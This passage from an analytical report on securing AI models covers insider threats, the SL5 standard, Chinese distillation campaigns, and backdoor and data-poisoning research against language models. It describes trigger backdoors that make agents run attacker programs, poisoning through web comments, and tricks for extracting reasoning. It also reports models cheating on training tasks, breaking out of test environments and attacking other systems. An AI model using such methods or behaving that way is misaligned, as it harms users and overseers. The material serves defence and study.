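An insider-threat programme begins with checks on applicants and continues throughout employment. The developer looks for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads at night, and withdraws people's access on the day they leave. Employees also need a way to report a suspicious approach from a stranger, or a debt that someone might exploit, without being punished.

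Thiergart and colleagues propose dividing staff into five tiers. People in the lowest tier undergo basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. For the two highest tiers, the developer interviews applicants and their referees and verifies what they say. It also closely monitors how people with the most sensitive access use its systems, and may restrict the work they do after leaving.

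No programme for monitoring staff can identify spies reliably, because spies are so rare. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and its monitoring flags 80% of spies and 1% of honest employees. It would flag about 20 honest people and one or two spies, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. The developer should treat a flag as a reason to look further, and check whether the flags fall mainly on staff from particular countries. If the programme drives away honest foreign researchers, the developer loses talent, and those who stay may be less willing to report an approach from their home government.

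### Keeping data encrypted while a chip uses it

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to do calculations, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement of which code it is running. The developer's system checks the signature and sends the decryption key for the weights only if the code is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory that the machine's operating system cannot read.

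This would be particularly valuable to Larkfield at the cloud company that serves its hospitals, because Larkfield would no longer have to trust all of the cloud company's administrators, only the chip's manufacturer and the approved code. It could similarly protect the defence ministry's isolated copy.

Current hardware does not yet do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and code checks still depend on a secure area in the machine's ordinary processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor also threatens the AI chip. Manufacturers also do not promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to leak the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless alone. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not rely on the ordinary processor for security and has the AI chip check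 the sequence of tasks. A developer could instead restrict its chips to a few larger operations that it has checked in combination. It could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its software would be harder to write.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing the fourth most important area of AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights the eighth. Neither is among the six areas they considered most cost-effective. A developer that has not yet reduced the number of copies of its weights should probably do that before adopting either measure.

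### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a builder or buyer could follow. It is designed to defend against the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, a state running a top-priority operation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the document.

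Thiergart and colleagues designed their protected network mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They argue that such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network therefore has no connection to any outside network. It supports training and internal use, but not an ordinary commercial API service. Larkfield could not put its hospital model there and continue to serve the hospitals.

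This network contains smaller weight enclaves, which hold the weights and as little software as possible. Developers must test and sign any code before it runs there. Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and staff must use encrypted drives to move anything that exceeds the limit on outgoing data. Encrypted links can connect other parts of the network in different cities, but each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

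The standard has 43 controls in ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply-chain risk management
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

The families come from a catalogue that the American government already uses for its own systems, and the 43 controls add to or change that catalogue. A developer that met all 43 would therefore still need many ordinary high-security controls before it could claim SL5.

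Version 0.1 concentrates on work that takes years. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray electronic signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. These features are much easier to plan before construction than to add to a working data centre. Hardware takes even longer, because chip manufacturers need years to develop security features. A developer that wants better confidential computing in 2029 has to ask for it while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Staffing also slows the work, because the developer has to set up a vetting system, work out what employment law allows and perhaps get help from the government.

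The task force wants laboratories to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it running within six months of that decision. The aim is sensible, but the task force does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. If nobody can secure those links, a developer might be unable to train one model across several sites, unless it could manage with daily deliveries of drives. A courier who took four hours to deliver a terabyte would match a connection of about 556 megabits a second, but the chips would have to wait for each delivery or work from old results.

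The standard also requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it for hidden attacks, although it says that no known method detects these reliably. Buyers should therefore treat the standard as a plan for building a secure laboratory, since nobody can yet use it to certify that a laboratory is secure.

### Why ideas are harder to confine

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models may not need the weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing a method that halved computing needs would therefore give a rival the equivalent of about eight months of the whole field's progress. It would also save the rival $150 million on each training run that would otherwise need $300 million of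 computing.

Such a method may fit on one page. The 1-megabit-per-second limit that delays the theft of the weights for 93 days would delay a page of 3,000 characters for about a fortieth of a second. Research secrets are also in documents, code and chat messages on hundreds of computers, and in researchers' memories. California, where several leading laboratories are based, bars most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing researchers to pass on secrets, but an employer would struggle to prove that one had.

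The RAND study found 44 ways these secrets could leak. Its experts considered human weaknesses and poor procedures highly useful to all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Secrets often leak without theft, when a researcher says too much in a conference talk or over dinner.

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose 40 researchers at Larkfield develop a new training method in eight parts. If they all know everything, a spy needs to recruit only one of them. If each team of five knows only its own part, and two project leaders know the whole, the spy needs one of the leaders or someone from every team. RAND combines this with other measures, which become stricter at each level.

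| Level for research secrets | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and normal good practice, with some division of information at level 2 |
| 3 | Formal labels for sensitive information, an insider programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, suppliers who see only part of the work, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

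The weights still need suitable protection alongside these measures, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a particular level for every developer. They believe most developers could start on the first three levels now, and those that may later need level 4 or 5 should already be planning the buildings and staff checks.

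Level 3 is a reasonable choice for Larkfield, because many secrets lose their value once a rival discovers the method independently or someone publishes it. A developer that restricted every conversation to protect an idea for eight months could easily lose more than the idea was worth. Level 4 makes more sense for the few methods that would give others dangerous abilities, regardless of how quickly the rest of the field advances.

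### Speed, staffing and openness

Most of these protections take time from people the developer would rather have doing research. Suppose that 200 engineers at Larkfield each make two requests a day for access to the weights, and a colleague needs ten minutes to check each request properly. The checks would take about 67 hours a day, the work of eight full-time employees. Larkfield could cut this to less than seven hours by spending one minute on each request, but few reviewers would then notice a bad one. It would do better to reduce the number of requests, for example by moving most experiments to a smaller model that is not worth stealing.

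Rules for approving software slow down research too, because researchers often want to try new code several times a day. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce these delays by letting AI models run their experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. Code that accesses the weights still has to wait for testing and a signature.

At the highest levels of security, the developer also has fewer people to hire from. Some researchers will not accept close monitoring or limits on travel, and others may fail a government check because of where their relatives live. Compartmentalisation and secrecy can also make models less safe. A researcher who sees only one part of a training method may not notice that it interacts badly with another, and outside scientists cannot point out errors in an unpublished method.

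Developers can fairly complain about these costs, especially when their competitors do not pay them. But they do not have to apply the strictest rules to everything. If Larkfield trained separate models for its customers, it could reserve enclaves and the most demanding staff checks for the model that can write attacks.

Doing little to protect model weights is also becoming riskier. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weight security to become harder as it adds computers from suppliers with uneven security. The company also expects that better defences against copying its models through the API will make stealing the weights more attractive.

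### Controls that exist only on paper

An assessor should look first at how much activity a security control covers, because a policy document cannot show whether the control works. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents inside the company, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If an intruder made ten requests, the monitor would have about a 94% chance of checking at least one at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in the traffic checked at the lower rate. A yes-or-no question about whether traffic is monitored would not reveal this difference in coverage.

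Exceptions to security controls are another warning sign, particularly old ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so nothing alerted staff. These filters do not protect model weights, but the same mistake could disable a control that does. For each important control, an assessor should ask who can switch it off, who receives a warning and when the exception expires.

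A security barrier may also have a gap that nobody has checked for. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic runs some automatic tests on its own systems to try to prevent this kind of error, such as confirming that two machines cannot exchange data if they shouldn't be able to. Records of such tests, including the failures, are much better evidence that barriers work than a diagram of the network.

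Larkfield could test its limit on outgoing data by storing a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers beside the weights and asking a trusted team to send it out without warning the security staff. At the limit of 1 megabit a second, the transfer should take about 22 hours, and the security staff should stop it long before it finishes. If the whole file arrives in 13 minutes, the data is leaving at about 100 megabits a second and the limit is not being enforced.

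## Preventing copying and misuse of access through the product

Larkfield's limit on outgoing data does nothing to prevent distillation, because a rival can buy the answers it needs to train its own model without access to the weights. Other customers may get past the filters and use the model to attack someone else, which doesn't require access to the weights either.

### How distillation works

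A company that wants to copy a skill, such as repairing software, writes thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the good answers. Then it trains its own model (the student) to answer in the same way, tests it, and writes more tasks in the areas where the student is still weak. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts so that training can reward the good ones.

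Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, unauthorized copying on an industrial scale, usually through fraudulent accounts.

The student model acquires some of the teacher model's behaviour but not its weights. The student's owner still needs chips, engineers and a fairly capable model to start from, and even millions of answers cover only part of the teacher's knowledge. But the gains can extend beyond the copied tasks. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers rarely mention those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost every task.

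The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student, whose owner decides whether to build new ones. In an April 2026 memo, the White House also complained about lost guardrails, but it was referring to those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The campaigns of 2026

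In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic published much higher figures in September.

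| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice. The counts also cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. An exchange is also not necessarily a piece of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software.

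According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained some of their material from their own customers. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received answers from Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect the conversations.

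Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. In February it cited network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but outsiders cannot check this evidence. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and said the activity began in late 2024 or earlier. Their advisory supports Anthropic's attribution but is not fully independent, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

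### The replies, and how much copying explains

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's government later rejected the American claims again and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), and had not received an answer from Alibaba by then. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

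Critics also point to how American developers obtained their own training data. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and want over $3 billion, while Anthropic argues that its copying was fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is always wrong to train on other people's work without permission, but it does not excuse using stolen credit cards or false identities, or forwarding customers' data to a foreign company without telling them. Developers have to guard against that conduct however the dispute over copying is resolved.

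The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. According to CyberScoop, the three American agencies go further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports export controls on chips, and Chinese progress without American help would suggest that the controls are failing.

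The number of exchanges does not determine how much a model gains from copied answers, because a small set of good examples may teach it more than millions of poor ones. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so it clearly valued the answers, but how much its own model gained is unknown. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied answers. Only the accused companies could do that with their actual data, and they have no reason to publish the result. The estimate that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

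### Accounts, regions and patterns

Copiers can partly get around a limit on each account by using more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep that pace. That would be expensive but possible, since Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once. The same limit would also hinder honest companies, whose coding agents could easily reach it in a morning.

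Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Resellers get round the restriction with foreign internet connections, false names and keys stolen from legitimate customers. Blocking suspicious connections also blocks some honest people who use privacy software or travel.

Identity checks make false accounts harder to create. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country. It has also tightened checks in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most. These checks are hardest for small customers with little paperwork, and they don't stop someone who uses a real company's stolen key. Anthropic once banned the operators of a platform that served virologists in unsupported countries. The operators returned within days, and within weeks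 they were using subscriptions under new identities.

The developer can learn more by looking at many requests together. A single request to analyse data is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Anthropic also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban all the accounts together. Alibaba still had a second pool of accounts ready when it lost the first.

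### Making the answers less useful

Blocking most requests may not be enough to stop a distillation attack. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 151,000 would still have got through, 15 times that transcript threshold. Developers therefore also try to make each transcript less useful for training another model.

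Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool calls, since these can reveal its reasoning. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its live service and measuring how much they improved. With the defences on, the fine-tuned models improved clearly less in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed.

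Anthropic nevertheless describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one channel for a few days after Fable 5's launch, and by mid-July the full combination protected only that model. The fine-tuning test is good evidence about copying from ordinary transcripts, but weaker evidence about a rival that keeps looking for ways to bypass the defences. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to extract the full reasoning, and then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn an encrypted reference back into the reasoning it stood for. Fable 5.1 now stops new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common method of extracting reasoning.

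Summaries also don't stop a rival from using the teacher model to grade its own model's answers, because the rival needs only the grades. And they make it harder for honest customers to investigate errors. If one of the banks' agents wrongly refused a refund, the auditor would have only a summary of the model's reasoning, which might leave out the mistake.

### Sharing what each company sees

Zhipu's campaign to copy cyber abilities shows why one developer may miss part of an attack. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's best model. Zhipu used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Each American company could therefore see only half of the operation. Fable's stronger safeguards had also diverted the campaign to less protected models.

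Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such attempts. Anthropic says antitrust law makes this harder because it restricts what competitors can discuss. Those rules exist for good reason, because if three companies that dominate a market share a blacklist, a start-up wrongly suspected by one could lose access to all three. The companies can reduce that danger by exchanging technical details of attacks, such as payment patterns, and letting each company decide for itself what to do about the customer.

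Governments have promised to help, but in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. According to Osmonbekov (2026), American export controls still did not cover large-scale distillation in June.

### Vetted access to models that can attack

The developer of a model with strong cyber abilities has to worry about both how customers use its answers now and what models they might train on them. Filtering requests is difficult because a defender and an attacker can send exactly the same request to find a flaw in a program. The developer can tell them apart only by knowing who they are and which systems they are responsible for.

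In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. The model's successor, Mythos 5, is also available only by invitation. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5, which the public can buy, has the same weights but more filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who defeats those filters therefore gains much of the capability that the invitation requirement was meant to restrict. OpenAI similarly reserves the least restricted versions of its cyber models for approved users.

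Anthropic also now considers vetted programmes the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It reached this view after finding scientists whose work could lead to either medicines or weapons.

The developer decides who gets access, at least at first, so a private company controls which banks and hospitals can find their flaws before attackers do. The company also has a commercial reason to favour large customers. The US government can intervene too. Two days after Anthropic's letter to the senators, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic switched off public access to both worldwide, according to *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026). A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as an American bank but has no say in what the developer or the US government decides.

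It would be better for governments and developers to divide the job of deciding who gets access. Governments should decide which countries and organisations to exclude, in published rules that a court can review, because these are questions of foreign policy. Developers should choose among the remaining applicants by published criteria, such as how many people depend on the software an applicant maintains. Someone outside the developer's sales department should hear appeals. Organisations that aren't admitted still need the resulting fixes quickly, or the programme will protect only its members.

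### The contractors' key

Vetting customers did not stop others from getting access to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, contractors working for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key to it. According to The Next Web, the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then shut the contractors out within 90 minutes, but this quick response depended on someone else noticing the access first.

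Press reports at the time described an online group that included an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. These reports may describe the same incident, since the supplier, the model and the timing fit, but guessing a location differs somewhat from exploiting a flaw to get a key.

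IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques. Anthropic had about 50,000 people working through its feedback platforms and left their vetting to outside suppliers. Anthropic now says that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers. If only one contractor in 10,000 were willing to misuse access, there would still be five such people.

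Nobody can vet 50,000 people well enough to trust all of them with a restricted model, though better background checks would help. The developer should issue keys that work only for the assigned task and expire when it ends. It should also receive an alert the first time a supplier's key is used to access a restricted model. An assessor should ask for a list of everyone who can send requests to that model, including suppliers and testers, and compare it with the list of approved customers.

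### Keeping requests or keeping nothing

Detecting misuse across many requests requires a record of them. Suppose a weak filter flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of those in a hacking campaign. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 requests an ordinary customer would collect about 10 flags and a campaign about 50, and hardly any ordinary customer would reach 30. A hospital's infectious-disease ward might trip a biology filter every day, so the developer also has to compare each customer's flags with that customer's own history.

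If the developer counts flags without storing the text, its staff will know that something is wrong but not what, and they will not be able to search earlier text for a newly discovered kind of attack.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping requests to its most capable models for 30 days. The company has caught criminals using a customer's stolen key to attack that customer, and in several cases it detected them only by comparing many requests. Anthropic also describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Keeping requests for 30 days would cover that whole period, while keeping them for seven would miss the beginning. People also exploit promises to store nothing. The virologists' platform, for example, used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

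Banks and governments still have good reasons to refuse. While investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek, Anthropic found live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a user probably linked to the Chinese army had uploaded. Anthropic also says developers can now see threats that governments cannot. A foreign ministry could reasonably conclude that an American company's staff, and anyone who broke into the company's records, could read its secrets too.

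Larkfield can offer each customer a different arrangement, based on what the model can do and how much harm a leak would cause.

| Customer | Who keeps the text | What Larkfield can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Larkfield, for 30 days, with card numbers masked | Flagged requests, with a record of each time staff open one | A spy could read up to 30 days of disputes |
| Hospitals | The hospital | Counts of requests and flags, from the cloud provider | Slower investigations, because Larkfield has to ask for the text |
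| Ministry's isolated copy | The ministry | Nothing, unless the ministry reports a problem | The ministry has to investigate its own staff |
| Ministry's use of the ordinary API | Larkfield, for 30 days, in a separate store | Flagged requests, open only to security-cleared staff | The store is an obvious target for foreign spies |

The banks should accept storage because a thief with one of their keys could approve refunds, and a leak would do less lasting harm to them than to the hospitals. The hospitals also don't need a model that can write attacks. Larkfield would have much less misuse to look for, and could safely store nothing, if it gave them a separate model that only sorts referrals.

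If Larkfield sells a bank the full model and agrees that nobody will keep records of the bank's requests, it cannot see how people use a dangerous ability. When a bank asks for these terms, Larkfield should offer it a weaker model, or let the bank keep the records itself on condition that an independent examiner can search them.

Larkfield has the least control over the ministry's isolated copy. It can supply detection software and train the ministry's security officers to use it, but it cannot make them look at the results. The contract could require the ministry to have an inspector from outside the unit that uses the model, with the power to read the logs and suspend accounts.

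## Keeping models and agents free of tampering

By reading the logs, the ministry's inspector can catch staff who misuse Larkfield's model, but the logs may look normal if someone has altered the model itself. Theft would not make the model's forecasts worse, but if an enemy tampered with the model, the ministry would keep ordering spare parts based on forecasts the enemy had influenced. A bank's tampered agents could handle thousands of disputes correctly while approving every claim from one group of fraudsters, and the good results would give the bank no reason to investigate. Theft may do more harm to the world at large, but a hidden change is often worse for the customer because the customer keeps trusting the product.

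### Where a change can enter

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. Malicious code hidden in a model's files can run as soon as someone loads them, and ordinary malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights contains no code for these scanners to find, because it is a rule the model has learned, such as "if this phrase appears, do that".

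| Way in | What an attacker could do | First protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish documents that a developer later collects from the web | Records of where the data came from, and filters |
| Outside software | Alter a program that the training or serving code relies on | Fixed, approved versions and malware scans |
| Fine-tuning | Add examples to the much smaller data set that shapes final behaviour | Review of examples and checks on suppliers |
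| Staff access | Edit or swap the weights directly | Two people for every release |
| Hardware | Supply a counterfeit or altered component | Inspection and testing before installation |
| Updates after approval | Replace the approved model, or change the software around it | Comparison of the running system with the approved one |

The last row covers more than the weights. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an attacker can leave a clean model alone and plant a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory, a plug-in or a configuration file. A customer who approved only the model would miss an instruction planted in any of these places.

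Flaws also get into training by accident, and reviewers' failure to catch some of them suggests they might miss deliberate ones too. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because they were broken, misconfigured or open to cheating by models. Human reviewers had dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms. As an experiment, the company later trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. An insider who slipped such tasks into training might therefore do serious damage without planting any trigger.

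### The 250-document experiment

Researchers once assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

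With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team also fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold.

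Gibberish is a convenient behavior to test because researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. It is also about the simplest thing a model can learn to do wrong, and any customer would notice it. The result does not show that 250 documents could make a model underestimate demand for one type of engine part while forecasting everything else correctly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor. They also did not try to get poisoned documents into a real developer's data.

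### From gibberish to harmful actions

Work published in 2026 has filled some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data in all later stages to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. It could be an odd string of punctuation or an ordinary folder name containing a particular company's name. A victim's own request might easily include such a folder name.

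With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command for 92.7% of the requests that contained the folder name, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million weights. The punctuation trigger worked for only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model. These figures count a request as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of about 8% per attempt. Even that rate is dangerous in an agent that thousands of people use all day.

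The attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. Hu and colleagues' figures imply roughly 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, only 1.4% of requests produced the command. The researchers did not test the more effective folder-name trigger with so few documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many poisoned documents an attacker could get into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. After text extraction and filtering, about 0.13% of all pages would carry an attacker's comment into the training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages and post on the roughly 6,500 with comment sections, which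 a spammer could manage. Placing 500,000 would take about 13 million comments, which a state could probably post but would struggle to hide. Someone who owned popular websites or worked for the developer could poison the data more easily.

Studies have reached different results on whether later training removes the poison. Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one brand to another. In their largest model, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but ordinary instruction training cut that increase to less than three points, and the cut was bigger in larger models. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived better in larger models. One plausible explanation is that ordinary conversations correct a general preference but never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they leave the behavior tied to that trigger intact. Both teams tested models far smaller than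 commercial ones.

Attackers can also poison fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean training on people's preferences switched it off. But the same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, and Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that safety training could leave a backdoor in place. Developers should therefore not rely on later training to remove backdoors.

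### Records, signatures and separate hands

Filtering the data helps, but filters have to be very good. One that caught 99% of 500,000 poisoned documents would let through 5,000, and half that number still had a faint effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The poisoned documents in that experiment also read like ordinary technical notes, with nothing obvious to filter out. Graf and colleagues suggest treating visitors' comments separately from a page's main text and comparing copies of the page over time to spot sudden additions.

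Developers also need records of where each batch of data came from, when they collected it and which models they trained on it. If a developer learns two years later that a source was poisoned, it can use the records to work out which customers to warn. Without the records, it might have to suspect every model it sells.

Signatures let customers detect changes made to a model after training. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the finished files and signs it with a secret key. The customer recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing even one weight among a trillion changes the fingerprint. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them, but they may have been compromised before then. The malicious SolarWinds updates carried the company's genuine signature because the intruders had added their code before the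 signing.

Anyone who could alter a model must not have access to the process that signs it. At Larkfield, the engineers who train a model should not approve its release, and the people who approve it should not hold the signing key. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models. These controls prevent a single bribed engineer from getting an altered model to customers.

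The last step is to check that the approved model is the one in use. The ministry can do this by recalculating the fingerprint of the files on its own machines. The banks never see the weights, so they can instead send Larkfield's service the same few hundred test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. This would reveal a careless substitution but not a dormant backdoor. The signed statements used in confidential computing would give the banks better evidence once chips can supply them reliably.

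### Tests for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner exploits the fact that a poisoned model often memorises the examples that taught it the backdoor, and the right prompts can make it repeat fragments of them. The scanner collects these fragments, looks for phrases that change the model's behaviour in unusual ways, and ranks them as possible triggers. Matsuoka reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

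Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. BAIT, which won both language-model rounds of an American government research competition according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), has a similar limitation. It tries each possible first word of a hidden output and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the words that follow. In practice, BAIT may miss the true first word because it doesn't stand out enough.

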